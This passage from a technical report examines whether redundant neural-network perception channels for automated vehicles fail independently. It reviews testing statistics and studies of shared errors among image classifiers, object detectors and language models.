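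Two channels could in principle do better than independence, but this would make ρ only slightly negative. If A and B never failed together, ρ would be about −0.0001, whereas channels that do worse than independence can have a ρ anywhere between 0 and 1.

With three channels, the correlation ρ for each pair is not enough to determine the system's failure rate. If p = 0.0001 for each channel and ρ = 0.01 for each pair, a 2-out-of-3 system, which fails when at least two channels do, fails on between one and three inputs in a million, depending on how often all three fail together. If the channels failed independently, the rate would be three in 100 million. A 1-out-of-3 system fails only when all three channels do, so Gottschalk and colleagues add a correlation between the third channel's failures and the joint failures of the first two. If that correlation is also 0.01, adding the third channel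 cuts the failure rate by a factor of ten, compared with 10,000 if its failures were independent.

### How much testing independence would save

Suppose a developer wants to show that a system fails on at most a share r of its inputs. If the true rate were r, the chance of no failures in N separate inputs would be (1 − r)^N, or about e^(−rN). This falls to 5% when N = −ln(0.05)/r, roughly 3/r, so a run of 3/r inputs without a failure rules out a rate of r or worse with 95% confidence. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, trace the same rule in ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard for hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. If a failure does occur, the system has not passed, and the developer cannot just extend the run, because that would raise the chance of passing a bad system.

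Showing directly that a system fails at most once in 100 million inputs takes about 300 million inputs. If the system consists of two independent channels, the developer only has to show that each fails at most once in 10,000. For 95% confidence in both results together, each needs 97.5%, which takes about 37,000 inputs per channel, or 74,000 in all, about 4,000 times fewer than the direct test. ISO 21448 lets developers set smaller test targets for redundant channels in this way, but according to Betschinske and colleagues, developers must first analyse whether the channels share failure modes and account for any dependence in the statistics.

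Gottschalk and colleagues estimate how many labelled images such a test would need for cars. In Germany in 2019, 3,046 people died on the roads, about one for every 250 million kilometres driven. In their most favourable case, a test needs one labelled image, or frame, for every 10 metres. They multiply the resulting number of frames by 3 for 95% confidence, by 10 on the assumption that people will expect machines to be at least ten times safer than human drivers, and by 2 because perception may account for only half of the permitted risk. This gives 1.5 trillion frames, which would cost about 1.2 trillion euros to label, a third of Germany's economic output that year. Their least favourable assumptions give 23,000 trillion frames.

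| Test | Frames, most favourable case | Frames, least favourable case |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system, directly | 1.5 trillion | 23,000 trillion |
| Two channels, independent | 52.2 million | 98.9 billion |
| Two channels, ρ = 0.01 | 36.9 billion | 494 trillion |
| Three channels, independent | 1.54 million | 1.95 billion |
| Three channels, correlations of 0.01 | 5.04 billion | 94 trillion |

At Gottschalk and colleagues' lowest price per frame, labelling for two independent channels would cost about 40 million euros, which a car maker can afford. With a correlation of ρ = 0.01 between the channels, it would cost about 29 billion. The 40 million figure is too high, because they combine a tolerable risk per kilometre with a number of tests per frame. Using per-frame values throughout gives about 5.2 million euros. This correction makes independence even more valuable, since a small correlation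 then adds even more to the cost.

The saving in test data depends on showing that ρ is small enough. In the most favourable case, the system is allowed to fail on two in a trillion frames. Two independent channels could then each fail on 1.4 in a million, and ρ would have to be about that small. Gottschalk and colleagues assume the best case, in which the true correlation is exactly zero, and calculate how many frames it takes for the confidence interval around the measured value to become that narrow. They use Ronald Fisher's approximation, in which the width of the interval shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of tests. This gives N ≈ z²/p_tol, where p_tol is the system's allowed failure probability and z is 1.96 for a two-sided 95% interval. The result is 1.9 trillion frames. (They use a z of 1.645, which belongs to a 90% interval, and so get 1.4 trillion.) Showing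 that the channels are independent enough therefore takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly.

### Checking the argument by counting joint failures

Fisher derived his interval for normally distributed variables. Failure indicators are almost always 0, and two independent channels would fail together fewer than three times on average in 1.4 trillion frames. A normal distribution does not describe a count that small, so the argument needs a check that does not assume normality.

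We can check Fisher's approximation by counting joint failures. When ρ equals p, the formula gives a joint failure probability of about 2p², or 2p_tol. To show that ρ is no larger than p, a test must therefore show that both channels fail together on at most four frames in a trillion. By the 3/r rule, this takes 750 billion frames without a joint failure, half as many as the direct test. But independent channels would have only a 22% chance of passing, because they would average 1.5 joint failures over that many frames. For an 80% chance of passing, they would need a test that allows up to 12 joint failures and runs for about 4.9 trillion frames. Fisher's approximation gives a result between these two, so its order of magnitude holds.

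The agreement is expected because a 1-out-of-2 system fails when both channels fail together. Showing that joint failures are as rare as independence predicts therefore requires testing the whole system.

Software engineers faced this problem long before neural networks. Butler and Finelli of NASA concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that separately written versions of a program fail independently at the failure rates life-critical systems require. They also thought the subjective arguments for independence were too weak to justify treating it as an axiom.

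One possible way to reduce the data needed is to drop the assumption that every joint perception failure kills someone, which Gottschalk and colleagues use to convert from road deaths to frames. Most missed pedestrians are not in the car's path, and Betschinske and colleagues describe how ISO 21448 lets developers multiply by the probability that a failure leads to harm. If one joint failure in 1,000 were fatal, the direct test would need 1.5 billion frames instead of 1.5 trillion. But the data needed to show independence would shrink by the same factor, so it would still take about as many frames as the direct test.

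A more promising idea is to test B only on inputs where A has failed. Betschinske and colleagues explain how the standard lets a developer split a rare hazard into a trigger and the probability that the system fails given the trigger, and estimate the two separately. For channels with p = 0.0001, the developer would need to see B succeed on about 15,000 of A's failures to show that ρ is no larger than p. If those failures come from ordinary driving, collecting them takes 150 million inputs, as many as counting joint failures directly. The method saves driving only if A's failures come from somewhere else, such as old recordings or a simulator. The developer must then show that these failures resemble the ones A would have on the road, which Betschinske and colleagues list as an unsolved part of the method.

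Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors*, are more hopeful. They find that testing a redundant set of sensors on the road is feasible if the sensors' errors depend only weakly on each other, though they call their figures an initial estimate. Betschinske and colleagues report that Berk's group modelled dependent errors with a beta-binomial distribution, in which the probability of an error varies between situations, much as difficulty does for Eckhardt and Lee. Their finding does not contradict Gottschalk's. With ρ = 0.01, two channels need 40 times fewer frames than a direct test, and a less demanding target could make that feasible. But the result assumes weak dependence, which also takes data to establish. To show that ρ is below 0.01 when p = 0.0001, a developer needs about three million inputs without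 a joint failure. That is 50 times fewer than the 150 million needed to show that ρ is no larger than p, but the smaller test only shows that the system fails at most about once in a million inputs, instead of once in 50 million.

All of these counts assume independent trials, but successive frames from a moving car are not independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes how failures cluster when a system's inputs enter a region where it fails and stay there for a while. Gottschalk and colleagues allow for this by taking one frame every 10 metres, which they describe as an ad hoc assumption. At that spacing, a car approaching a half-hidden pedestrian from 50 metres away would add five frames to the count, but these would perhaps amount to only one independent trial. The amount of data required may then be several times larger.

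### Correlations measured at high error rates

Researchers measure ρ on networks that fail often because no one can measure it directly at very low error rates. Gottschalk's networks, for instance, were wrong on about 10% of handwritten letters and about 30% of small photographs. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials and an accuracy of around 75%, never above 90%, because κ becomes unstable when errors are rare. If one network makes no errors in a test, κ is 0 however many errors the other makes. A channel that fails once in 10,000 inputs would get through a test of 1,000 images without an error about nine times out of ten, and the resulting κ of 0 would look like independence.

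The value of ρ measured at a 10% error rate is a poor guide to its value at one in 10,000, because ρ depends on which failures disappear as the networks improve. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, suppose that 20% of inputs are hard, and that half of all possible networks fail on each hard input and none fail on the others. The networks then have an error rate of 10% and a ρ of 0.44. Developers could reduce that error rate a thousandfold, to 0.0001, in two different ways.

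- The same 20% of inputs stay hard, but only one network in 2,000 now fails on each of them. Two networks then fail together on one input in 20 million, and ρ is 0.0004.
- The developers solve nearly all the hard inputs completely, and only 0.02% of inputs remain hard. Half of all networks still fail on each of those. Two networks then fail together on one input in 20,000, and ρ is 0.5.

Nobody could tell these two cases apart from the measurement at 10%, and they differ a thousandfold in how often the finished system fails.

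The limited evidence favours something like the second case, which fits Knight and Leveson's conjecture that testing leaves behind the widely shared mistakes. Gottschalk and colleagues sorted their test images by how confident the networks were. They found that ρ was close to 1 for the images the networks were most confident about, where errors should be rare, and between 0.23 and 0.45 for those they were least confident about. Wrong labels may explain part of this pattern. If a photograph of a cat is labelled "dog", two good networks will both answer "cat", and this will count as a joint failure. Wrong labels hardly matter when networks are wrong on 10% of images, but at one error in 10,000 even a few of them can make up most of the joint failures. Measuring ρ for very good channels therefore requires labels that are more reliable than the channels.

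## Separately trained networks and how often they fail together

The least expensive way to get a second learned channel is to train the same network again with a new random seed. Developers can go further by changing the architecture, meaning the number and arrangement of the network's layers, or by giving each network its own share of the training data. Researchers first measured how much these changes reduce shared errors on image classifiers, which assign one label to a whole picture. The best-known results date from 2020 and 2021 and use networks that are now old. They are still the best-controlled evidence, because small classifiers need so little compute that researchers can train dozens of them, changing one thing at a time. Object detectors are closer to what a vehicle needs, but their results are harder to interpret.

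### Sixteen classifiers and ten people

Geirhos and colleagues compared 16 convolutional networks, which recognise images by passing small filters over them. The oldest was AlexNet, from 2012, and the deepest had about 200 layers. All were trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The test used deliberately unusual images: 160 line drawings, 160 black silhouettes, and 1,280 pictures that gave one object's shape the surface texture of another. The networks and ten people sorted these images into the same 16 categories.

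The networks' errors overlapped more than the people's did on all three sets. Error consistency κ between two networks averaged 0.48 to 0.67, depending on the set, while κ between two people averaged 0.33 on the textured pictures. The most similar pair was DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, with a κ of 0.79, although they have 121 and 18 layers and connect them differently. Networks from the same family were somewhat more alike than networks from different families. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that combining such networks may help less than developers would like.

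The high overall level of κ is more reliable than any ranking of the pairs. Klein and colleagues calculated that even with 400 images the 95% confidence interval for κ is about 0.2 wide, and there were only 160 line drawings. When they re-examined published comparisons of this kind, they found that many of the differences between vision models were not statistically significant.

The networks were also poor at the task, averaging 23% accuracy on the line drawings against 87% for the people. With accuracies that far apart, κ between a person and a network cannot exceed about 0.09, so the near-zero values on the line drawings are weak evidence that people and networks fail independently. This problem affects the comparison between networks less because their accuracies were closer together. But that comparison used pictures unlike the networks' training data, and a vehicle's channels should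 mostly receive inputs similar to their own training data.

### Images that every network gets wrong

Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or Impossible*, studied the same question on ordinary photographs, using ImageNet's 50,000 held-out test images. They trained a small standard network, ResNet-18, and then variants, most of which differed from it in one respect, such as the random seed, the order of the examples, the learning rate, the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights), the length of training or the architecture. They also trained one pair of networks on separate halves of the training images.

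In every case κ was about 0.7. Changing the architecture to DenseNet-121 reduced the overlap hardly more than the usual slight randomness of GPU computation did. The networks were wrong on 31% of the images on average. At that rate, a κ of 0.7 means the second network also fails on about 79% of the images the first one gets wrong.

They also found that, between one pass through the training data and the next, a single ResNet-18 changed from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, on 12% of the images on average. Two separately trained networks with a κ of 0.7 differ on only about 13%. The two figures are surprisingly close, even though the 12% includes the early passes, when a network changes quickly.

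Meding and colleagues then looked at thirteen of their networks together. The right-hand column of the table shows the result expected if all images were equally hard and the networks failed independently.

| Result on an image | Thirteen networks | Independent networks |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 48.2% | 0.8% |
| Some right, some wrong | 37.5% | 99.2% |
| All wrong | 14.3% | 0.00002% |

All thirteen networks failed on about 7,150 of the 50,000 images. If their errors were independent, this would probably not have happened on even one image. Because of these shared failures, a voter that chooses among the networks' answers cannot be right on more than 85.7% of the images, and it would reach that figure only if it picked a correct answer whenever any network gave one. Nearly half of an average network's errors were on images that the other twelve also got wrong. A second network could correct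 about a fifth of the first one's errors, and the other eleven together could correct another third.

In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, the difficulty function θ was close to 0 or 1 for most images. Meding and colleagues could not reproduce the pattern with smoother distributions of difficulty, in which most images are easy and progressively fewer are harder. They needed a distribution with a peak at each end. This kind of distribution is the worst for redundancy because, for a given error rate, the variance of θ, and therefore the rate of joint failure, is largest when every image is either trivial or impossible.

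They repeated the exercise with eleven networks chosen to be radically different, including a vision transformer (which compares patches of an image instead of passing filters over it) and CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images together with text. This time 46.0% of the images were trivial and 11.5% impossible. These shares include images on which one network differed from the rest, unlike the shares for the thirteen variants, so they overstate how alike the eleven were.

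When the researchers removed the trivial and impossible images from the test, κ fell sharply, to nearly zero in many pairs of networks. They take this as proof that different designs lead to different decisions, which the extreme images had hidden. Part of the drop comes from the selection itself, because removing the images on which all networks agree necessarily lowers the remaining agreement. Eckhardt and Lee would predict the rest, because versions fail independently when difficulty is held constant. Neither explanation helps a vehicle, because it cannot leave out the impossible images.

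People can partly predict which images every network will miss. Nine observers saw pairs of images, one that every network had got right and one that every network had missed, and picked out the harder one 81% of the time. In a second experiment, observers rated how unusually each image presented its objects. The networks were right on 61% of the normally presented images and 34% of those presented very unusually.

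### Networks that learn from different data

Gottschalk and colleagues used much smaller networks, with two or three convolutional layers, and simpler images from EMNIST (handwritten letters) and CIFAR-10 (tiny colour photographs of animals and vehicles). They trained pairs of networks, varying whether the two shared training data, architecture and initialiser (the rule for drawing the starting weights). Each figure is an average over ten runs. The "both wrong" columns were calculated for this report from ρ and the average accuracy, using the formula for p_system given earlier.

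| What the two networks share | EMNIST: ρ | Accuracy | Both wrong | CIFAR-10: ρ | Accuracy | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data, architecture, initialiser | 0.71 | 91.2% | 6.5% | 0.73 | 72.3% | 22.3% |
| Data, initialiser | 0.71 | 91.1% | 6.5% | 0.74 | 72.1% | 22.7% |
| Data | 0.71 | 91.1% | 6.5% | 0.74 | 72.1% | 22.6% |
| Architecture, initialiser | 0.58 | 89.7% | 6.5% | 0.66 | 66.1% | 26.3% |
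| None of the three | 0.58 | 89.6% | 6.5% | 0.65 | 66.3% | 25.9% |

The networks in the first row must still differ in their random draws, because otherwise they would be identical and ρ would be 1. So 0.71 and 0.73 are roughly the values of ρ that result from changing only the seed. Adding a third layer or changing the initialiser made no further difference. Splitting the training data into two separate halves did lower ρ, and Gottschalk and colleagues identify this as the change with the biggest effect.

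A lower ρ did not make the pairs safer, because the networks trained on separate data were also less accurate. On the letters the two effects cancelled out, and joint failures stayed at 6.5%. On the photographs joint failures rose from about 22% to 26%. Gottschalk and colleagues write that they gave every network half of the training data, so that networks with shared data would have no advantage. If so, it is odd that accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by six points when the halves were different. Perhaps the networks with shared data saw all of the training data. The table would then show the choice facing a developer with a fixed set of labelled images, who can train both networks on the whole set or split it between them. Splitting it would not have reduced joint failures.

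Meding and colleagues also trained a pair of networks on separate halves of ImageNet, and their κ stayed at about 0.7. The result probably differs from Gottschalk's because of the size of the halves. Half of ImageNet is about 640,000 images, and a network can learn almost the same things from any two random samples that large. Half of Gottschalk's training set was 30,000 letters or about 19,000 photographs, small enough for one half to contain useful examples that the other lacked. If this is right, splitting reduces the overlap in errors mainly when each half is too small for the task.

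### Errors made with confidence

Gottschalk and colleagues found that ρ was highest where the networks were most confident. They measured confidence by entropy, a measure of how widely a classifier spreads its probability over the possible classes. They added the two networks' entropies for each image and sorted the test images by this sum into eight groups of equal size. The table gives ρ for four of the groups.

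| Group | EMNIST, all shared | EMNIST, none shared | CIFAR-10, all shared | CIFAR-10, none shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most confident) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| 6 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| 8 (least confident) | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.23 |

Separate training data made a clear difference in the middle groups and almost none among the most confident answers (group 1). One reason is that one network can be right and the other wrong on an image in group 1 only if the two are almost certain of different classes. That rarely happens, so any errors in the group are almost bound to be joint errors.

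Such errors can come from images that look like something else or from wrong labels, and wrong labels could easily produce the figures at the top of the table. Suppose that a share w of a group's labels is wrong and that the networks also fail independently, each on a share e of the images. For small shares, ρ is then about w/(w + e). If one label in 1,000 is wrong and each network's own errors affect one image in 100,000, ρ is about 0.99. Each EMNIST group has 8,200 images, so eight wrong labels and no other errors would give a ρ of 1. Gottschalk and colleagues did not check the labels or report how many errors each group contained, so their data don't show whether wrong labels produced the high figures.

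Wrong labels cannot explain the overall correlation, however. To produce a ρ of 0.73 at the 28% error rate on CIFAR-10, more than a fifth of the labels would have to be wrong, and far fewer are. Meding and colleagues cite an estimate that about 6% of ImageNet's test images are mislabeled, a higher rate than CIFAR-10's, and they found that these accounted for only a small part of the images that every network missed. But their networks failed on 31% of the images, and wrong labels matter far more in a channel that rarely fails. Having several people relabel the few images on which both networks were confidently wrong would be an easy way to find out how much wrong labels matter.

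Engineers often propose another safeguard, in which a network hands over to a fallback when it is unsure. This removes the errors in the lower rows of the table, which a second network has some chance of catching anyway, but it leaves any errors that both networks make with confidence and that turn out to be real.

### Seven object detectors in a simulator

Nagao and Machida drove a simulated car through one town in CARLA, a driving simulator, and recorded 2,000 images from each of five forward-facing cameras. They ran seven object detectors on the images from the central camera. Three of them, YOLOv5n, YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n, belong to the YOLO family of fast detectors. RT-DETR is a transformer, and SSD is an older design from 2016. RetinaNet and FCOS locate objects differently, but each use a ResNet-50 network to extract features from the image.

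Among all 21 detector pairs, coverage by object was highest for FCOS with SSD, at 0.93. The three YOLO pairs scored between 0.84 and 0.85. All five detectors in the main comparison together reached 0.956, while YOLOv8n alone on all five cameras reached 0.903.

Coverage is hard to compare with the classifiers' ρ and κ, but coverage and certainty together allow a rough conversion. YOLOv8n alone is wrong on 19.4% of the entries in its list. With FCOS added, both are wrong on 7.8% of a longer list, which includes FCOS's own false alarms. The entries that both get right cannot outnumber those that YOLOv8n gets right, so the certainty figure implies that the list grew by at most 11%. FCOS therefore also fails on 40% to 44% of YOLOv8n's errors. The same calculation works for the other partners. It is approximate because it treats averages over images as if they came from one long list.

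| Added to YOLOv8n | Coverage | Certainty | YOLOv8n errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5n | 0.845 | 0.750 | 80–86% |
| YOLOv11n | 0.855 | 0.768 | 75–79% |
| SSD | 0.847 | 0.725 | 79–88% |
| RetinaNet | 0.900 | 0.761 | 52–55% |
| RT-DETR | 0.904 | 0.726 | 49–55% |
| FCOS | 0.922 | 0.729 | 40–44% |
| The same network on four other cameras | 0.903 | 0.687 | 50–59% |
| RT-DETR, RetinaNet, FCOS and SSD | 0.956 | 0.628 | 23–29% |

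The best single partner detector leaves two in five of YOLOv8n's errors uncorrected, and four partners together leave about a quarter. The voting rules tested achieved less than this coverage allows. RetinaNet alone had a mean average precision of 0.588. Voting among the first four or all five detectors reached at most 0.609, using four detectors and keeping objects reported by at least half of them. With all five, the same rule scored 0.559, worse than RetinaNet alone.

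The simulator supplies exact labels, so labeling errors are not a concern, but it represents real roads poorly. One rendered town contains a limited range of objects, lighting and clutter, and the detectors may well fail on different things in real photographs. The 2,000 images come from a continuous drive, so they contain far fewer than 2,000 separate situations. That is enough to distinguish 0.85 from 0.92, but not to rank FCOS with SSD (0.929) above FCOS with YOLOv11n (0.928). A sample of this size can only describe errors that occur every few frames, and it contains no information about failures that occur once in 10,000 inputs or less often.

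### Why architecture seems to matter for detectors

Architecture made almost no difference to the classifiers but apparently a large difference to the detectors. Nagao and Machida attribute high coverage to differences in architecture, but their figures only partly fit that explanation. SSD is built quite differently from the YOLO detectors, yet it shares as many of YOLOv8n's errors as YOLOv5n does. The six pairs drawn from the YOLO detectors and SSD have coverage between 0.84 and 0.86, while the fifteen pairs that include FCOS, RetinaNet or RT-DETR have coverage between 0.88 and 0.93.

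These three were also the most accurate detectors in the test. RT-DETR scored only slightly higher than YOLOv8n (0.530 against 0.522), while SSD scored much lower (0.427). The "n" in the YOLO names marks the smallest model of each generation. If larger detectors find distant pedestrians that small ones miss, they will correct many of a small detector's errors simply by being better. The classifier studies avoided this problem because they compared networks with similar accuracies. Nagao and Machida give single-detector coverage only for YOLOv8n, so their results don't show how much of the 0.922 FCOS would have reached alone. One sign that architecture itself matters is that RetinaNet, the best detector by mean average precision, adds the least to FCOS, with which it shares its feature extractor, though the margin is small.

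The choice of measure does not explain the contrast. On a common scale, the classifiers with shared training data repeat 74% to 80% of each other's errors, and the YOLO detectors fall in much the same range. The error rate does not explain it either. YOLOv8n was wrong on 19% of its entries, between the 9% of the letter classifiers and the 31% of the ImageNet networks.

The task may explain part of it. A classifier can only get the class wrong, while a detector can also miss a small object, draw the box in the wrong place or report the same object twice. A detector's architecture determines how finely it searches the image and how it handles overlapping boxes, so two designs have more ways to fail differently. No one has tested this explanation by comparing detectors of equal ability.

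*No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) ranks pairs of classifiers by how differently they were trained, from a new random start to a different dataset. The more the training methods differed, the more often exactly one of the two networks was right. Meding's variants and Gottschalk's small networks are near the random-start end of this ranking. Nagao and Machida do not state which images and settings they used to train each detector, so the differences they attribute to architecture may come partly from training.

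## Common training data, pretrained models and errors that transfer

Two classifiers trained on the same images repeat about three quarters of each other's errors, and using a different architecture hardly changes that. In Littlewood and Miller's terms, the same inputs are hard for both development processes, so the causes must be something the processes share. These may be the cues in the training images, the rare cases missing from them, the rules and mistakes in the labels, or weights copied from an earlier network. Changing the random seed removes none of these, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

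### Shortcuts in the training images

A feature is a pattern in the input that a network responds to, such as an outline or a texture. Some features, called shortcuts, predict the right label in the training images but have no reliable connection to the object. If nearly all the training photographs of cows show grass, a network can learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow and then miss a cow on a beach. Two networks of different design trained on these photographs can both learn this shortcut and miss the same cow.

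*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) suggests that networks make similar errors because they use similar shortcuts. It extended the earlier comparison of 16 classifiers with people to 52 networks and 17 sets of distorted images. On sketches, most of the networks failed on mostly the same images, whatever their architecture or training objective. If shortcuts are the reason, two networks with the same architecture and very different training data should share fewer errors than two networks with different architectures and the same data. A network that is too restricted to use the usual shortcuts should also share fewer errors with a standard network than a flexible network does. The table gives error consistency κ between a standard ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and four other networks.

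| Compared with ResNet-50 | Sketches | Repainted images | Edges only | Silhouettes | Shape against texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 (another architecture) | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| ResNet-50 trained on repainted images | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| ViT-S (a vision transformer) | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| BagNet-9 (sees only small patches) | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.44 |

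The repainted images come from Stylized-ImageNet, which contains the ImageNet photographs in the styles of various paintings, so that texture no longer identifies an object's class. Training the same architecture on them lowered κ to 0.31 on average, compared with 0.66 for a different architecture trained on the original photographs. On silhouettes, however, the two values were close, at 0.67 and 0.71 respectively. The lack of texture in silhouettes does not by itself explain this, because the edge images have no texture either, and κ fell to 0.10 on them.

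BagNet-9 fits the other prediction, except on images where shape and texture conflict. On those, it overlaps with ResNet-50 almost as much as the transformer does. Geirhos and colleagues say that BagNet-9 may still be flexible enough to find the same rule on those images, or that the hypothesis may be wrong.

Some of the drop in κ probably comes from a difference in accuracy, since a network trained on repainted images should do much better on them than an ordinary one. If one network is right on 40% of the images and the other on 80%, κ cannot exceed 0.29 even if their errors overlap as much as possible. Training data plausibly matters more than architecture, but how much more is uncertain.

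Repainting removes one kind of cue from the photographs and leaves their labels unchanged. Splitting a dataset at random gives each channel different photographs with the same cues, which probably explains why random splits helped so little in Meding's and Gottschalk's experiments. To remove shared shortcuts, the second channel needs a different kind of data, such as data from other places or other types of camera, rather than another sample of the same data.

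Changing only the training objective adds little diversity. Geirhos and colleagues tested eight networks that had learned from ImageNet without labels and found only marginal differences from ordinary networks trained with labels. Networks trained with one of these methods, SimCLR, were much better on noisy and low-contrast images, but SimCLR also used a different set of random alterations to the training images, such as cropping and colour changes. Ordinary networks trained with the same alterations behaved just like SimCLR's.

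In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, networks that differed in both training objective and large training dataset made uncorrelated errors. Combining them improved accuracy because each specialised in different parts of the data. Outside perception, *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems* (2024) describes two-class classifiers that shared neither training examples nor input features. Their errors had a covariance of about 0.01, whereas classifiers that are right 60% of the time and fail on exactly the same inputs would have a covariance of 0.24. The error correlation ρ was therefore roughly 0.04, which is close to independence for classifiers that are wrong so often, but not for channels that rarely fail.

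### Counting the features that networks share

If shared features cause shared errors, pairs of networks that share more features should make more of the same mistakes. Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2023) tested this on CIFAR-10 in *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*. They trained 20 ResNet-18 networks, each on a random 45,000 of the 50,000 training images.

Such a network turns an image into a long list of numbers before it chooses a class. For each network, the researchers reduced that list to the 50 combinations of numbers that varied most from image to image and treated each combination as a feature. Two networks share a feature if a combination in one rises and falls with a combination in the other across the test images. For every pair of networks, the researchers counted the shared features and divided the number of shared mistakes by the average number of mistakes the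 two networks made.

Every pair of networks shared more than 35% of its mistakes, and this minimum rose almost steadily with the number of shared features. Pairs with few shared features varied widely in how many mistakes they shared. The researchers repeated the count with networks of 24 different architectures and found a stronger link, with two exceptions. Among pairs that shared between four and eleven features, the number of shared mistakes looked random. Pairs that shared only one to three features mostly shared few mistakes, but not always, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that networks can make similar mistakes using different features. A developer could therefore use a high count of shared features to reject a pair of channels, but could not rely on a low count to approve one.

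### Rare cases that every dataset lacks

In the same study, the more images contained a feature, the more of the 20 networks had learned it. The images the networks were least sure about contained many rare features, and the images with the most features tended to show unusual examples of a class or objects from rare viewpoints. These images resemble the pictures of unusually presented objects that Meding's networks mostly got wrong.

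Jiang and colleagues built a simple model from these observations. A network recognises an image if it has learned at least one of the image's features, and otherwise it guesses between two classes. In their starting example, 70% of images are ordinary, each with 5 of 20 common features, and 30% are rare, each with 10 of 180 rare features. For each class, a network learns seven common features and three rare ones. It has learned none of the features in 8% of ordinary images and 84% of rare ones. It guesses wrong on half of these images, so its overall error rate is 15.5%.

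If two such networks failed independently, both would be wrong on 2.4% of images. In the model, both are wrong on 9.7%, four times as often, because the rare images are hard for both and because networks that share any feature are assumed to make the same guess 90% of the time. The rare images have the same effect as the hard inputs in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

Adding networks helps in this model because each one learns different rare features, but it cannot help with features missing from the training data. Suppose half of the 180 rare features never appear in training. About one rare image in 1,300 then contains only missing features, and every channel must guess. If the guesses of two channels still agree 90% of the time, both fail for this reason alone on about one input in 10,000. These numbers are invented, but the rate does not fall when a developer changes the seed or the architecture,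 or trains more networks on the same data.

The evidence for this cause is indirect. A vehicle towed backwards at an angle, like the pickup in Phoenix, is probably rare in anyone's recordings, and two companies that drive in the same cities and weather will tend to lack the same scenes. Collecting data separately for each channel reduces the overlap only if the sources differ, and even then nobody can list the cases that both collections lack.

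### Labels

Annotation instructions can make channels fail together. If annotators are told to skip any pedestrian who is more than three quarters hidden, every channel trained on their labels learns to ignore such people. If the test images were labelled under the same instructions, the test counts these misses as correct, so the joint failure never appears in ρ, κ or any other measure. Random annotation mistakes do less damage in training, because a network trained on many examples mostly averages them out.

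Geirhos and colleagues tested whether ImageNet's wrong labels explain why networks fail on distorted images. They used CLIP to relabel all 1.3 million training images and trained a ResNet-50 on the new labels. It did no better on distorted images than a ResNet-50 trained on the original labels, so label mistakes are unlikely to be the main reason why ordinary networks fail on them. The experiment measured accuracy but not the overlap between the two networks' errors. It also provides little evidence about channels that rarely fail.

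Developers also use one model to label recordings automatically and then train other networks on those labels. If one model labels the training data for several channels, they all learn its consistent errors. In the CLIP experiment, CLIP was far more robust to distortion than the network trained on its labels, which suggests that the network learned CLIP's answers for the training images but not its behaviour on unusual ones.

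Testing is a bigger worry, because the labelling model may also supply the answers that developers test against. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used the answers of each developer's most accurate model as the answer key for other models. The key overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the one that supplied it, especially those from the same developer, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever both models gave it. It understated the accuracy of better models. In the same way, an automatically labelled road test would favour channels that share the labeller's errors.

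The remedy is to use separate annotators and instructions for each channel, separate labelling models with different training data, and a test set that people have labelled without seeing any model's output. An experiment could measure the benefit by training one pair of detectors on a single model's labels and each detector in a second pair on a different model's labels, then comparing how often the two detectors in each pair miss the same objects on human-labelled images.

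### Pretrained backbones

Developers usually build a perception network from a backbone, a network already trained on a large general dataset, and adapt it to the task with a smaller set of road images. Two channels that start from the same backbone begin with identical features. That may be why RetinaNet added the least to FCOS in Nagao and Machida's test.

*Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) compared the errors of 17 vision-language models from eight families on 20,001 questions about images. A family is a line of models from one developer, and three of the five models in the largest family were adapted from the same network. The average error correlation was 0.67 between models of the same family and 0.53 between models of different families.

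Models from the same family have more correlated errors, but using different families removes only a small part of the correlation. For two models that each fail on 20% of questions, the formula for p_system gives a joint failure rate of 14.7% at ρ = 0.67 and 12.5% at ρ = 0.53, compared with 4% if their errors were independent.

Bugaud calculates from the full table of pairwise correlations that the 17 models are worth about 2.9 independent voters. A more common formula, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) with ρ averaged over all pairs, gives about 1.7. Neither figure predicts how often a majority vote will be right. Voting with weights based on accuracy scored 86.7%, compared with 86.3% for the best single model. On 2.5% of the questions, the best model was right but the others outvoted it. Giving each model family one vote recovered about a quarter of the accuracy on these questions but lost some elsewhere,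 and a refined version raised overall accuracy by only half a percentage point.

A buyer cannot always tell that two models share an origin. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The rate was 97% for one of Meta's vision models and the related language model, as one would expect if the vision model was built on the language model. It was 99.9% for a Google model and one from the company Writer, although neither company has described a connection. Airbus faced a similar problem when its design teams chose parts from the same few suppliers. A manufacturer that buys two perception networks would need each supplier to disclose its backbone, since comparing the architectures does not reveal a common origin.

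### Do more accurate models share more errors?

Kim and colleagues compared 349 language models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first set and 60% on the second. Picking among the wrong answers at random would have given 13% and 33%. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the rate was about 5 percentage points higher on the first set and 13 higher on the second, after accounting for whether they shared a developer.

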